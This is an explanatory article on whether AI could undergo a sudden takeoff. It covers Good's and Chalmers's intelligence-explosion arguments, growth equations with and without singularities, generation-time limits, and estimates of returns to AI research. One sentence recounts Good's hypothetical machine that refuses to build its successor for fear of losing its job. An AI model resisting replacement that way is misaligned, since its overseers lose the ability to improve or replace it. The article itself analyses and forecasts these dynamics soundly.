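# Whether Machine Intelligence Could Take Off in a Sudden Jump, and Whether More Intelligence Means Better Decisions

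## What do "takeoff", "discontinuous" and "superhuman decisions" mean?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The idea dates from the 1960s, and most versions of it rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems can do AI research, so each generation can help build the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for anything from a loop in which people still do almost all of the research to one in which AI does all of it. He includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the stronger case, in which recursive self-improvement keeps speeding up progress until it reaches some limit.

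Two questions about takeoff are easy to confuse. The first is whether AI would break suddenly from its past trend or climb very quickly without a break. The second is whether a machine at least as intelligent as a person would make better decisions than people do. The answer to one doesn't settle the other. AI could leap ahead in mathematics and remain a poor judge of which projects deserve money, or it could improve gradually over thirty years until it made better decisions than any expert. Yet people who argue for a takeoff often assume that such a machine would make better decisions.

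### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first such machine, it can design one better than itself.
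4. The new machine is a better designer still, so the process repeats, and human intelligence is soon "left far behind".

The argument rests mostly on the definition. A machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at design, so anyone who accepts the first two steps must accept that too. The argument doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a machine, how much better each successor would be, or how long each round would take. Good thought it "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one, but the paper contains no calculation to support the figure. Good also considered a machine that refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, as in one science fiction story, and replied that it could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

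In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as explicit premises, so that a critic could see exactly what to deny. He distinguished three levels: "AI", at least as intelligent as an average human; "AI+", more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and "AI++", or superintelligence, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The premises are that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each premise applies only in the absence of what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

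Good's reasoning supports the last premise, the move from AI+ to AI++. The first machine more intelligent than any human would exceed its creator's intelligence by some margin δ. If a machine with that advantage can always build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, repeating the process eventually produces superintelligence. This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

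Whether a series of self-improving machines reaches superintelligence depends on how the gains change from one round to the next. Suppose that superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, a threshold that Chalmers uses as an example. If every machine builds a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, a series that starts at human level passes that threshold in 49 rounds. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, which is Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns, every machine will be less than 22 per cent more intelligent than the first, however many rounds follow.

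Chalmers notes that the thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. "Ten per cent more intelligent" also means little without an agreed scale. Chalmers accepts that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. The argument is therefore interesting only for scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

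Many writers call an intelligence explosion "the singularity", which causes confusion because the word has more than one meaning. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), used it for the point at which the creation of greater-than-human intelligence makes existing models of the future useless. He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030. In mathematics, the relevant kind of singularity is a finite date at which a modelled quantity reaches infinity. Vinge's singularity does not require anything to become infinite, and a growth curve can be very steep without having a mathematical singularity.

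### Speed and continuity

People often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably, as the textbook chapter *Takeoff* notes, but speed and continuity are separate properties. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or less, and discontinuous if progress jumps well above its earlier trend. This use of "discontinuous" is looser than the mathematical one. Issawiki's entry *Continuous takeoff* points out that a smooth curve can describe even the most abrupt takeoff.

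Four imagined takeoffs illustrate the combinations.

| | Continuous | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (months or less) | AI research has been accelerating steadily for years, and the same acceleration carries AI from human level to far beyond it in six months. | A new training method takes AI from human level to far beyond it in a week, and nothing in the earlier trend pointed to it. |
| Slow (years or more) | Each model is a little better than the last, and AI needs forty years to get from human level to far beyond it. | A breakthrough delivers fifteen years of progress at once. AI then returns to its old pace and takes decades over the rest. |

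People most often overlook the possibility that a takeoff could be both fast and continuous. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Only that final stretch is the takeoff proper, and it may or may not count as fast, but the forecast doesn't require a jump at any point.

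A feedback loop alone produces a rise of this kind. The research group AI Impacts makes this point in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). If each step of progress makes the next only a little faster, there is strictly no discontinuity, though people living through the rise might find it hard to notice the difference. Someone who expects a discontinuity needs a further reason, for example that the loop suddenly becomes possible at some threshold of ability.

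It also matters whether a jump produces AGI or follows it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel coined "sudden emergence" for a leap from mostly inconsequential systems to extremely capable ones. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* contrasts this with an "explosive aftermath", in which the dramatic growth starts once AGI exists. Good's argument is about the aftermath and gives no reason to think that the first ultraintelligent machine will itself arrive by surprise.

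The simplest way to make these terms measurable is to time the takeoff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A cut-off at "months or less" therefore includes all of his fast category and the quicker end of the moderate one. Timing is of little use unless people agree on when a takeoff starts and ends, and according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, the criteria for a takeoff having happened are usually ambiguous.

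Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to look at the economy instead. On his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double. "Slow" is therefore relative, since if a four-year doubling ended just as a one-year doubling began, the world economy would quadruple in five years and the takeoff would still count as slow. The test mainly captures whether a smaller acceleration comes before the larger one and gives people some warning, which has more to do with continuity than with speed.

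AI Impacts checked this pattern against estimates of world output since prehistory, looking for any period in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The clearest case was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years, having never before doubled in four thousand years or less. A second probable case, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, coincides with the beginning of agriculture, but the records for that period are sparse. On these figures, even the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, and a fast one in Christiano's sense would be the first in about five thousand years. However, output depends on how quickly firms and governments put AI to use, so a laboratory could have a vastly superhuman system for some time before it affected the economic statistics.

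A third approach measures discontinuity directly, as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that happen at once. Suppose the best score on some test has been rising by 10 points a year, and a new system suddenly raises it by 200. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 200 ÷ 10 = 20 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the time since the previous measurement, so if the last record was five years old, the jump counts as 15 years. This avoids counting a discontinuity when a field makes no progress for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in one step. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

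The size of a jump depends heavily on which curve the analyst draws through the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was far bigger than the ships before it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it around 400 years ahead of the earlier trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If the trend was hyperbolic, with the percentage rate itself rising, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Two people could disagree about whether the same graph of AI progress contains a discontinuity just because they assume different earlier trends, so anyone claiming a jump has to specify the trend it departs from.

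### Human level, intelligence and good decisions

The definition of takeoff relies on the phrase "human-level", which is ambiguous in two ways. The human may be an average person or the best expert, which is the difference between Chalmers's AI and AI+, and a takeoff might begin years earlier by the lower standard. The phrase may also refer to one skill or to all of them. To replace a person in a job, a machine must be good enough at every skill the job requires, and by the time its weakest skill is good enough, others may be far better than the job requires. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. A machine that is at least human-level at everything would probably be superhuman at many things. Recursive self-improvement, however, depends on skill at AI research, so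 it could start well before anyone describes AI as human-level in general.

Cognitive ability is what intelligence tests measure in people, such as skill with patterns, words and numbers. Many researchers believe that a single general factor, called *g*, is at its core, while others doubt that any one property should be called intelligence. Rationality, by contrast, means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. How closely cognitive ability and rationality go together in people is an empirical question.

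On a standard account of rational choice, which Good calls the "principle of rationality", an agent maximises expected utility. For each option, it multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. Good added that a rational agent must also allow for the resources it uses to handle information.

Decision quality is how well a choice can be expected to serve a stated goal, given the information available at the time. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing time for one experiment and wants to save as many days of later work as possible. Experiment A has a 60 per cent chance of saving ten days, and experiment B has a 20 per cent chance of saving twenty. The expected savings are 0.6 × 10 = 6 days for A and 0.2 × 20 = 4 days for B, so A is the better decision. This is true even if A fails and B would have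 worked, because nobody could have known that in advance.

A superhuman decision is a choice of higher decision quality than the best human experts would make with the same information. A machine that beats the experts only because it has seen more data has an advantage, but it has not shown that it decides better. High decision quality also doesn't make the goal good, since a machine could choose very well in pursuit of something nobody wants.

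Good's step from intelligence to design includes a claim about decisions. Building a better AI system involves many choices under uncertainty, including which problems to attack, which experiments deserve scarce computing time and whether a promising result is real. Research judgement is skill in making these choices. Good's machine has it by definition, because it surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but a real system that outscores people on intelligence tests may not.

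Chalmers's version of the argument makes this dependence easier to see. It replaces "intelligence" with any capacity G that amplifies itself, so that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. Programming ability might be an example. Another capacity H, one that people care about, will then explode along with G, but only if the two are suitably correlated. Chalmers suggests that intelligence might correlate well with the capacity to calculate and less well with the capacity for wisdom, and warns that correlations found in humans may not hold in machines. Good decision-making is an H, since people hope to get it from advanced AI, but it is also part of what it takes to design AI. If judgement lags behind other abilities, G itself may therefore grow more slowly than test scores would suggest.

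## Can a self-improvement loop run away to infinity?

Chalmers's series of machines, each 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, takes 49 rounds to reach superintelligence, but the example doesn't include the length of a round. To put dates on a takeoff, researchers usually write an equation that links the speed of AI progress to AI's current level. Some of these equations have solutions that reach infinity on a particular date. Hardly anyone in the field expects a real AI system to do that, but the conditions that make the solutions infinite show which features of the loop matter most.

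### The basic equation

Let A stand for AI capability and dA/dt for the rate at which it rises. The standard model is

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a constant that sets the overall pace and p is the feedback exponent. If A doubles, the rate of progress rises by a factor of 2^p.

When p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate of progress, so A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. With p = 0 there is no feedback, and A follows a straight line. When p is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises, which in this model always takes A to infinity at a finite date.

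Take p = 1.2, with k = 1, time in years and A = 1 at the start. Rearranging the equation gives A^(−1.2) dA = dt. Integrating both sides gives 5(1 − A^(−0.2)) = t, and solving for A gives

A(t) = (1 − t/5)^(−5)

The expression in brackets reaches zero after five years, so A becomes infinite then. The table compares this curve with two others that have the same k and starting point.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 1.2 |
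|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 5.1 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 11.9 | 134 | 312,500,000 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 148 | infinite |

With p = 1.2, the quantity can double infinitely many times in a finite time because each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the one before. The first takes about 0.65 years, and times that shrink by a fixed percentage add up to a finite total, in this case five years. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes about 0.69 years, so infinitely many doublings take for ever.

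The roboticist Hans Moravec showed that a small change in assumptions can push p above 1. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he supposed that computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to the world's total computing power. If computing power is in turn proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if knowledge increases both the speed of each computer and the number of computers, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, so p equals 2 and the model has a singularity. In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he solved the equation for every exponent of the form 1 + 1/n. With k and A both starting at 1, the singularity comes after n years, which is one year if p is 2, five if p is 1.2 and a hundred if p is 1.01. The singularity comes later as p approaches 1, but it disappears only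 when p reaches 1.

A model that ends in infinity can still be useful. Sandberg (2009) points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that theories of gravity also contain singularities, which only mark where those theories stop applying. Growth models can also stop applying after fitting the data for a long time. Several researchers found that estimates of past world population closely fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but since about 1970 population has grown more slowly than that curve predicts.

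### Where the exponent comes from

In the basic equation p is simply an assumption. Recent work on AI derives it from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published as *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Earlier growth models implied that economies with more researchers should grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted them. His central equation is

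dA/dt = D × L^a × A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and D is a constant for how productive researchers are.

The exponent a accounts for duplicated work. If a were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But some researchers pursue the same idea or get in one another's way, so a is usually below 1. With a = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, which is a 52 per cent increase.

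Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and the exponent b accounts for the remaining ones being harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, p = 1 − b, which is below 1. If b = 0.4, for example, each doubling of A reduces its percentage growth rate by about 24 per cent. Technology can keep growing exponentially only if research labour grows too.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure these quantities, focuses on the ratio r = a/b, which economists call the returns to research. When labour and technology are both growing exponentially, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of labour. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, r is 1.5, so 4 per cent annual growth in research labour sustains about 6 per cent annual growth in technology.

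AI changes the model because it can supply the labour. Suppose that AI can do research as well as people can, and let A measure its computational efficiency. An AI system that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then L = CA, where C is the amount of computing power, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = D × C^a × A^(1+a−b)

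If C stays fixed, this is the basic equation with p = 1 + a − b, so p exceeds 1 exactly when a exceeds b, or equivalently when r = a/b exceeds 1. In the example, p is 1.2. Each time A doubles, the extra AI researchers speed up progress by 52 per cent and the harder problems slow it by 24 per cent, so the growth rate rises by 15 per cent (1.52 × 0.76 ≈ 1.15).

Although r and p cross 1 together, they are different numbers. If a were 0.3 and b were 0.2, r would still be 1.5 but p would be only 1.1, and with k = 1 the singularity would come after ten years instead of five. An estimate of r therefore shows whether this model explodes but not how soon. Ord uses r for the feedback exponent, which is called p here.

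A measures efficiency, so in this version the amount of AI labour explodes. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound on an intelligence explosion, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But AI doesn't remove the difficulty that b represents. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones accept that an AI might absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can, which would remove one reason why research gets harder. If the good ideas themselves are running out, though, they point out that better researchers don't increase the number left to find.

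Jones's equation also assumes that a laboratory can always use more researchers, so even with a low value of a, progress can be arbitrarily fast if L is large enough. The economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it had, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Trammell adds to the equation a ceiling on how much research effort is useful at one time, which rises as people develop better ways to divide and coordinate the work. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result stands. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if it rises more slowly still, automation might raise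 the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In this model, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed computing power.

Other feedback could make an explosion easier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that make one another more productive, in an economy where higher output also funds more research. Growth explodes if this combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

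The loop can also run through several organisations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one used for the spread of a disease. It compares how much a small improvement raises research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes. Improvements compound if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own. If each also gains 0.5 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.2. Improvements can then compound across the industry even though neither laboratory could sustain the process alone.

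### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the basic equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity. Ord shows that this happens because the equation raises A to a power, and that in other equations growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity.

Suppose A rises at a rate f(A), where f is any function that stays positive. At level A, a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time for the climb. If the total is finite, there is a singularity. Otherwise, A may become enormous but is finite on every date.

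The function f(A) = A log A, with natural logarithms, falls into the second group. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. Starting from about 2.7, A reaches 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. After five years it has 65 digits, but it is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues would call this a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite, whereas a "Type II" explosion reaches infinity in finite time.

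Ord's example of how this could happen is a population of AI researchers who learn a little from one another. If there are A researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, their combined progress is proportional to A log A. Sandberg recounts that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made a similar argument in a discussion with Vinge and Moravec. When the number of Internet users doubles, twice as many people benefit, but the value to each rises only as the logarithm of the number of users. Kurzweil preferred this form partly because he found infinite knowledge implausible.

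A small change in the function can determine whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec found that A(1 + log A) gives a double exponential with no singularity, but that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, after about 1.6 years if A starts at 1. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to tell such functions apart. If only these equations mattered, growth that is super-exponential but never infinite would be little more than a curiosity.

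### The time each round takes

All the equations so far treat self-improvement as continuous, so each gain speeds up research immediately. In reality, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with research. The time one round of this loop takes is called the generation time, and Ord argues that singular growth depends on it much more than on the size of the gains.

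With p = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of A = 1, A reaches infinity after one year in the continuous equation. If gains instead arrive once a year, each equal to the square of A at the start of that year, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

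To allow for rounds that get shorter, Ord lets every round have its own length. He then proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times of all the rounds, continued without end, add up to a finite total.
2. A eventually passes every finite level if the rounds continue.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds are complete by any given date, so A is still finite. If A has an upper limit, even infinitely many rounds cannot raise it above that limit. If the generation times have a finite total and A has no upper limit, infinitely many rounds are complete by a finite date, and A passes every finite level before then.

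A self-improvement loop can reach a singularity only if its rounds add up to a finite time, and rounds can keep getting shorter without doing so. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, so a gain of a single point in each round is enough for a singularity. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, although they become so short that it takes 12,367 of them to fill the first ten years. In that case no gain is large enough, even if every round multiplies A by more than all the previous rounds combined.

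Forecasters often describe AI progress by its doubling time, which can be misleading here. In the example with yearly rounds, A rises from 42 to 1,806 in the fourth year, which is equivalent to doubling every 2.2 months. In the fifth year, the equivalent is 1.1 months. The doubling time approaches zero, but there is no singularity because each generation still takes a year. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey, notes that bigger gains don't necessarily make rounds shorter. A new model could be much better than the last and still need just as long to train its successor.

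### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a self-improvement loop in which each round is shorter than the last in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years until AI systems take over the research that produces the doublings. Because these systems run on the computers they improve, each doubling makes them run twice as fast and halves the time needed for the next. The rounds last two years, one year, half a year and so on, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

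Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, because engineers need at least that long to make and test new chips. The first four rounds are unaffected, since the fourth takes exactly three months. From the fifth round on, each round takes three months instead of getting shorter.

| Round | Computing speed afterwards | Round ends, no floor | Round ends, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
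| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 years | 4.25 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | two minutes before 4 years | 7.75 years |

After four years, computers with the floor are 32 times as fast as at the start, not infinitely fast. From then on their speed doubles four times a year, which is ordinary exponential growth at eight times the original pace.

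Solomonoff's own model also had a singularity, but it included money. He assumed that the cost of computing initially halves every four years, and that it falls faster as AI enlarges the community of computer scientists. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, AI equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget. Solomonoff treated the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought it very likely that the effective community would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years in the middle case.

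Nobody has shown that the generation time of AI research could approach zero. Ord points out that the loops run at very different speeds. Replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades, and improving the main training run of a language model could take months. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds. But the fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements if the rest stays the same.

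Training time may still fall a long way. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought treats training time as one of two main obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone. Better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so Forethought suggests AI researchers could keep shortening them. Trammell's objection applies here too, because some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips don't shorten that sequence.

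Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion with continuous equations in which each improvement feeds back into research after a delay. However much research a laboratory does, a small extra gain cannot compound faster than the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the limit is 0.405 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.81 a year, so the gain would take at least ten months to double. To go faster, the laboratory would have to shorten the delay or strengthen the feedback.

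Any minimum generation time rules out a singularity, but its length matters greatly in practice. If every generation doubled AI capability, a three-month minimum would allow four doublings a year, while a three-day minimum would allow about 120.

### The phases of an explosion

If the generation time has a floor and AI capability has a ceiling, an explosion would pass through several phases. Ord describes them for the case in which every round improves AI by the same percentage:

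1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, which shortens the rounds. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines.
4. AI approaches its ceiling, and progress slows and levels off.

Solomonoff's example with a floor begins in the second phase and enters the third after 3.75 years. It has no fourth phase because it sets no limit on computing speed. In reality, the kind of chip, the design of neural networks or a lack of training data could set the ceiling, and any of these might stop progress well below the limits of intelligence itself. A new approach to AI could then raise the ceiling and restart progress.

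These phases make it risky to extrapolate from a short stretch of data. Suppose that a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. On the basic equation, this would imply p above 1 and a coming singularity. But Ord notes that if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points every month, the measure would be finite on every date. The same three months would also fit the second phase, in which the rise in growth rates soon ends. Whether A reaches infinity depends on its entire future path, so data from a limited period can't settle it.

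An explosion can also be dangerous without being singular or even super-exponential. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### When only the measure becomes infinite

Some descriptions of growth, like Chalmers's argument, depend on the choice of scale. A chess player's Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a measure of playing strength. When a chess program's Elo rating rises linearly, that measure grows exponentially, and both descriptions are correct.

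If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does too, so switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove the singularity. Some other changes of measure can remove it, because a measure with no upper limit may correspond to one that has a limit.

Suppose an AI system fails at 10 per cent of tasks of a certain kind, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point every month. At the start it fails on average once in 10 tasks, after five months once in 20, after nine months once in 100, and after ten months never. The average number of tasks per failure goes to infinity because reliability reaches 100 per cent. Its growth follows the basic equation exactly, with p = 2, although the system improves at a steady rate and plays no part in improving itself.

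Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from the way something is measured. For decades physicists were unsure whether the singularity at the edge of a black hole was real, and it turned out to be a coordinate singularity. METR's time horizon, a popular measure based on the length of tasks AI can complete, behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between failures. It could become infinite for an AI system that was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the system was slow to learn or lacked creativity.

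Even unlimited computational efficiency might not produce every ability, including good judgement. Much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that more computing power would necessarily produce the same success on problems without such a check. Many important decisions fall into this group, since nobody can quickly verify whether a company chose the right strategy or a laboratory chose the right line of research.

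### An explosion is not a jump

The curve with p = 1.2 reaches infinity after five years, but it rises continuously until then. A is growing by about 1.4 per cent a day after four years, and by about 15 per cent a day five weeks before the singularity. Even then, each day's growth rate is close to that of the day before. Forethought's argument for a software intelligence explosion likewise assumes only ordinary improvements that feed back into research, with no discontinuous jumps.

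The choice of trend can make such a curve look like a discontinuity, as it did with the *Great Eastern*. An analyst who expected exponential growth from the start would predict an A of 55 after four years, but A would actually be 3,125, which the exponential reaches only after eight years. AI would be four years ahead of the trend, but it would have built up that lead gradually.

A loop that runs in rounds improves in steps, but in Solomonoff's example each step is just another doubling. Outsiders could still see a jump. If a laboratory completed ten rounds in private and released only the last model, the public would see all ten doublings at once, a roughly thousandfold improvement.

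The beginning of an explosion may be equally hard to notice. Moravec remarked that one of his singular curves rises very slowly at first and might later be mistaken for an exponential. In Burtsev's model, the feedback in AI research can become self-sustaining before anyone can distinguish the acceleration from ordinary progress. Progress can also be rapid when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, so speed alone doesn't show whether an explosion has begun.

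## Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In Jones's model, a loop in which AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips sustains itself only if the returns to research (r) exceed 1. Below that, automation could still speed up progress greatly, but the speedup would fade.

### Estimating r

We can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose the computing power needed for a given result halves every 15 months and research effort doubles every 20 months. Then r is 20 ÷ 15, or about 1.33.

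In Forethought's March 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such rates from several areas of machine learning and computer science. For example, OpenAI found that the best image recognition systems of 2017 took an eighteenth as much computing power to run as those of 2012 with the same accuracy, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers in a field as a proxy for research effort. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, so r is probably above 1.

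*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. Its 22 authors include Eth, Davidson and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper uses estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are much wider. Two of the three extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

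There are several reasons for this uncertainty, and they don't all point the same way:

- **Computing power grew at the same time.** Some software improvements only pay off in very large models, so estimates may credit researchers with gains that depended on more chips. This would make r too high.
- **Most estimates cover only pretraining**, the first and largest stage of training a language model. They leave out later training and better tools, which would make r too low.
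- **Nobody measures research effort directly.** Ho and Whitfill counted the authors who had published in a field. If outsiders also contribute, and their numbers grow at a different rate, the estimate could be wrong in either direction.
- **The estimates measure how efficiently developers train models.** The size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how cheaply the models run, and r may differ between the two.

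Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

That timetable depends on more than r. In the notation of Jones's equation, Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b. With a at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should keep a below 1. If a is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. The loop still sustains itself, but people have twice as long to react.

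In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software improvements alone would fit more than three years of progress into less than one. They put the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20 per cent. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the contribution from more computing power. These forecasts come from a simulation with very uncertain inputs, so they mostly reflect what Davidson and Houlden believe about those inputs. Both have argued at length for taking an explosion seriously, yet they consider a jump of more than ten years unlikely.

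### Harder ideas

In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken far more research labour over time, and AI may follow the same pattern.

The usual reply is that r already reflects this, and that the additional AI researchers more than compensate when r is above 1. If software efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, the same chips could run a hundred times as many AI researchers after two and a half years. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

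This reply works only while r remains above 1. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a laboratory automates its researchers without adding chips, a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

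How much this matters depends on how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, and laboratories respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so clever researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by designing better ones. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute.

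The table shows how much useful research effort rises when a laboratory adds researchers but no computing power. It uses the standard formula and gives the two inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times the effort | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |

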